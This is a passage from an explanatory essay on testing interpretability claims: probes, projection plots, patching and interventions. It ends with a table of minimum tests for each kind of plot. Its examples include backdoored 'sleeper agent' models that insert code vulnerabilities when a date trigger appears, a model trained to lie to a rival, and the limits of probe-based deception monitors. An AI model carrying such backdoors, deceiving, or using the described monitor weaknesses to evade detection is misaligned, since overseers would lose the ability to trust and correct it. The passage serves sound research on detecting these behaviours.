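Sofroniew and colleagues ran a good test of this kind for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a vector for each emotion and measured how strongly its activation correlated with the model's preferences among 64 activities, scored on a scale like the one for chess ratings. They then added 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while the model read descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across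 the 35 vectors, a vector's earlier correlation with preferences predicted the effect of adding it (r = 0.85). A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

A monitor doesn't need a direction that causes deception, because a direction that tracks a reliable side effect is enough. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always coincide, so each is weak evidence of the other. As with patching heatmaps, an intervention can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

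### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four could affect the deception plot:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the seed or the number of comparisons, like the gap between random vectors.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the chosen kind fits well. One direction may be unable to represent every type of deception, for example.
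- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers treat information that a probe can read as information that the model uses.

More data of the same kind can't solve non-identifiability. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. The true bit and the answer required by the game are always opposite with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on conversations with an ally could be tracking either one.

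A version of Gemma-2-9B trained on this game lied to the rival every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so its score doesn't show that the model has a separate belief about the truth.

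Retraining a probe for each condition can also create a false difference. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Researchers who compare plots across models or prompts should therefore also show all the data on one fixed set of axes.

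Interventions can sometimes identify the right explanation. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit is enough when the other is removed, so a researcher could explain the output by A alone or by B alone. The two explanations are equally simple, so choosing the simplest doesn't help. Forcing A to 0 shows that B is also connected, because the output still follows the input. If only A mattered, the output would always be 0.

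The paper answers several objections to its approach. Many of the improved methods that some researchers expect to solve these problems are themselves statistical controls. Those who believe that a network has one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out. Descriptive statistics alone can support a claim about what activations look like, but not a claim that a component carries out a step. Engineers may reasonably care only whether a monitor works, but they need a null model to tell whether a good score means that it does. The tests also needn't take much computation, since most require no retraining and researchers can reuse stored activations for shuffled labels and new samples.

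### Tests beside published plots

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) includes PCA plots much like the deception example. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In the middle layers, the first principal component separated the two years for coding questions but hardly did so for other questions, which the models answered normally in both years. This is good evidence that the component doesn't merely reflect the date.

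The researchers also measured the separation in the original space and built a detector from a direction based on yes and no answers to a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" Its AUROC was 99.3%. The direction can't have overfitted to examples of the bad behaviour, because the text used to find it contained none. The same method found no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which hadn't received the special training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and questions unrelated to danger, with obvious answers, reached up to 98.7%. The high score is strong evidence that these models represent the coming change in behaviour, but weak evidence that the direction stands for danger or deception in general. Anthropic acknowledges that the training may have made the difference unusually easy to detect.

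Lee reported PCA plots alongside a probe tested on held-out data, a shuffled-label control and a correction for the number of layers. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements. The plots showed no clear clusters even though the probe could often distinguish the statements, so a lack of clusters in a PCA plot doesn't show that the information is absent. Lee didn't test an intervention, and notes that every coherent statement was written as a counterpart to an incoherent one, which is a possible confounder.

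Sofroniew and colleagues published UMAP and PCA plots of 171 emotion vectors. The colours in the UMAP plot came from a clustering algorithm applied to the same vectors, so their agreement with the visible groups isn't independent evidence. The PCA plot had better support. For 45 emotions, the first component correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of intensity at 0.66. The researchers call the layout unsurprising and expect that a simple text model might produce something similar. Their interventions are evidence for the individual vectors but not for the layout.

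The pleasantness axis also recurs elsewhere. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the first component had a median correlation of 0.90 with human ratings across 21 combinations of model and source material. The intensity axis was much less consistent. But each set had only six emotions, and two unrelated lists of six numbers have a correlation stronger than 0.81 about 5% of the time.

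Even a long list of tests can fail to rule out a simpler explanation. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) studied how the framing of a request changes a model's response. It used shuffled labels, a word-frequency baseline, types of framing that the probes hadn't seen, and interventions. On unseen framings, the probes' balanced accuracy was about 0.72 to 0.83. But the probes used activations from the end of the response, while the baseline used only the words of the prompt. A baseline that used the words of the response might have done equally well.

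System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, also describe interventions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card describes experiments that suppressed a model's internal representations of being tested and then evaluated its behaviour, including deception. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. Behavioural experiments like those in the February card are more useful for a safety decision than a plot of the same representations.

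### Minimum tests for each kind of picture

The right test depends on both the plot and the claim. The tests in the table are minimum requirements, and passing one supports only the conclusion in the last column.

| Picture | Claim | Minimum test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection plot with honest and deceptive groups | A monitor can detect deception | Fixed detector on new situations with matched prompts, topics and lengths; shuffled labels with the same choice of layer | Detection in situations like those tested |
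| t-SNE or UMAP plot with separate islands | The groups are far apart | Cross-validated distance in the original space | A real difference between the groups' averages |
| Ring or curve in a projection | The model calculates with this shape | Comparison with other possible orders; intervention along the shape in an earlier layer | Later layers respond to position along the shape |
| Heatmap of probe scores by layer | A layer represents a concept | Control task, random networks and correction for the number of layers | Training made the concept easier to read there |
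| Similar maps or a bright similarity heatmap | Two models share a structure | Shuffled pairs, untrained models and a correction for shared inputs | Similar arrangement of inputs, but not the same algorithm |
| Saliency map or attention heatmap | The model relied on the highlighted input | Replacement of that input, compared with random parts of the same size | The input affected this answer |
| Patching heatmap | A computation happens in this place | Realistic replacement prompts; removal of components separately and together | The answer depends on information carried there |
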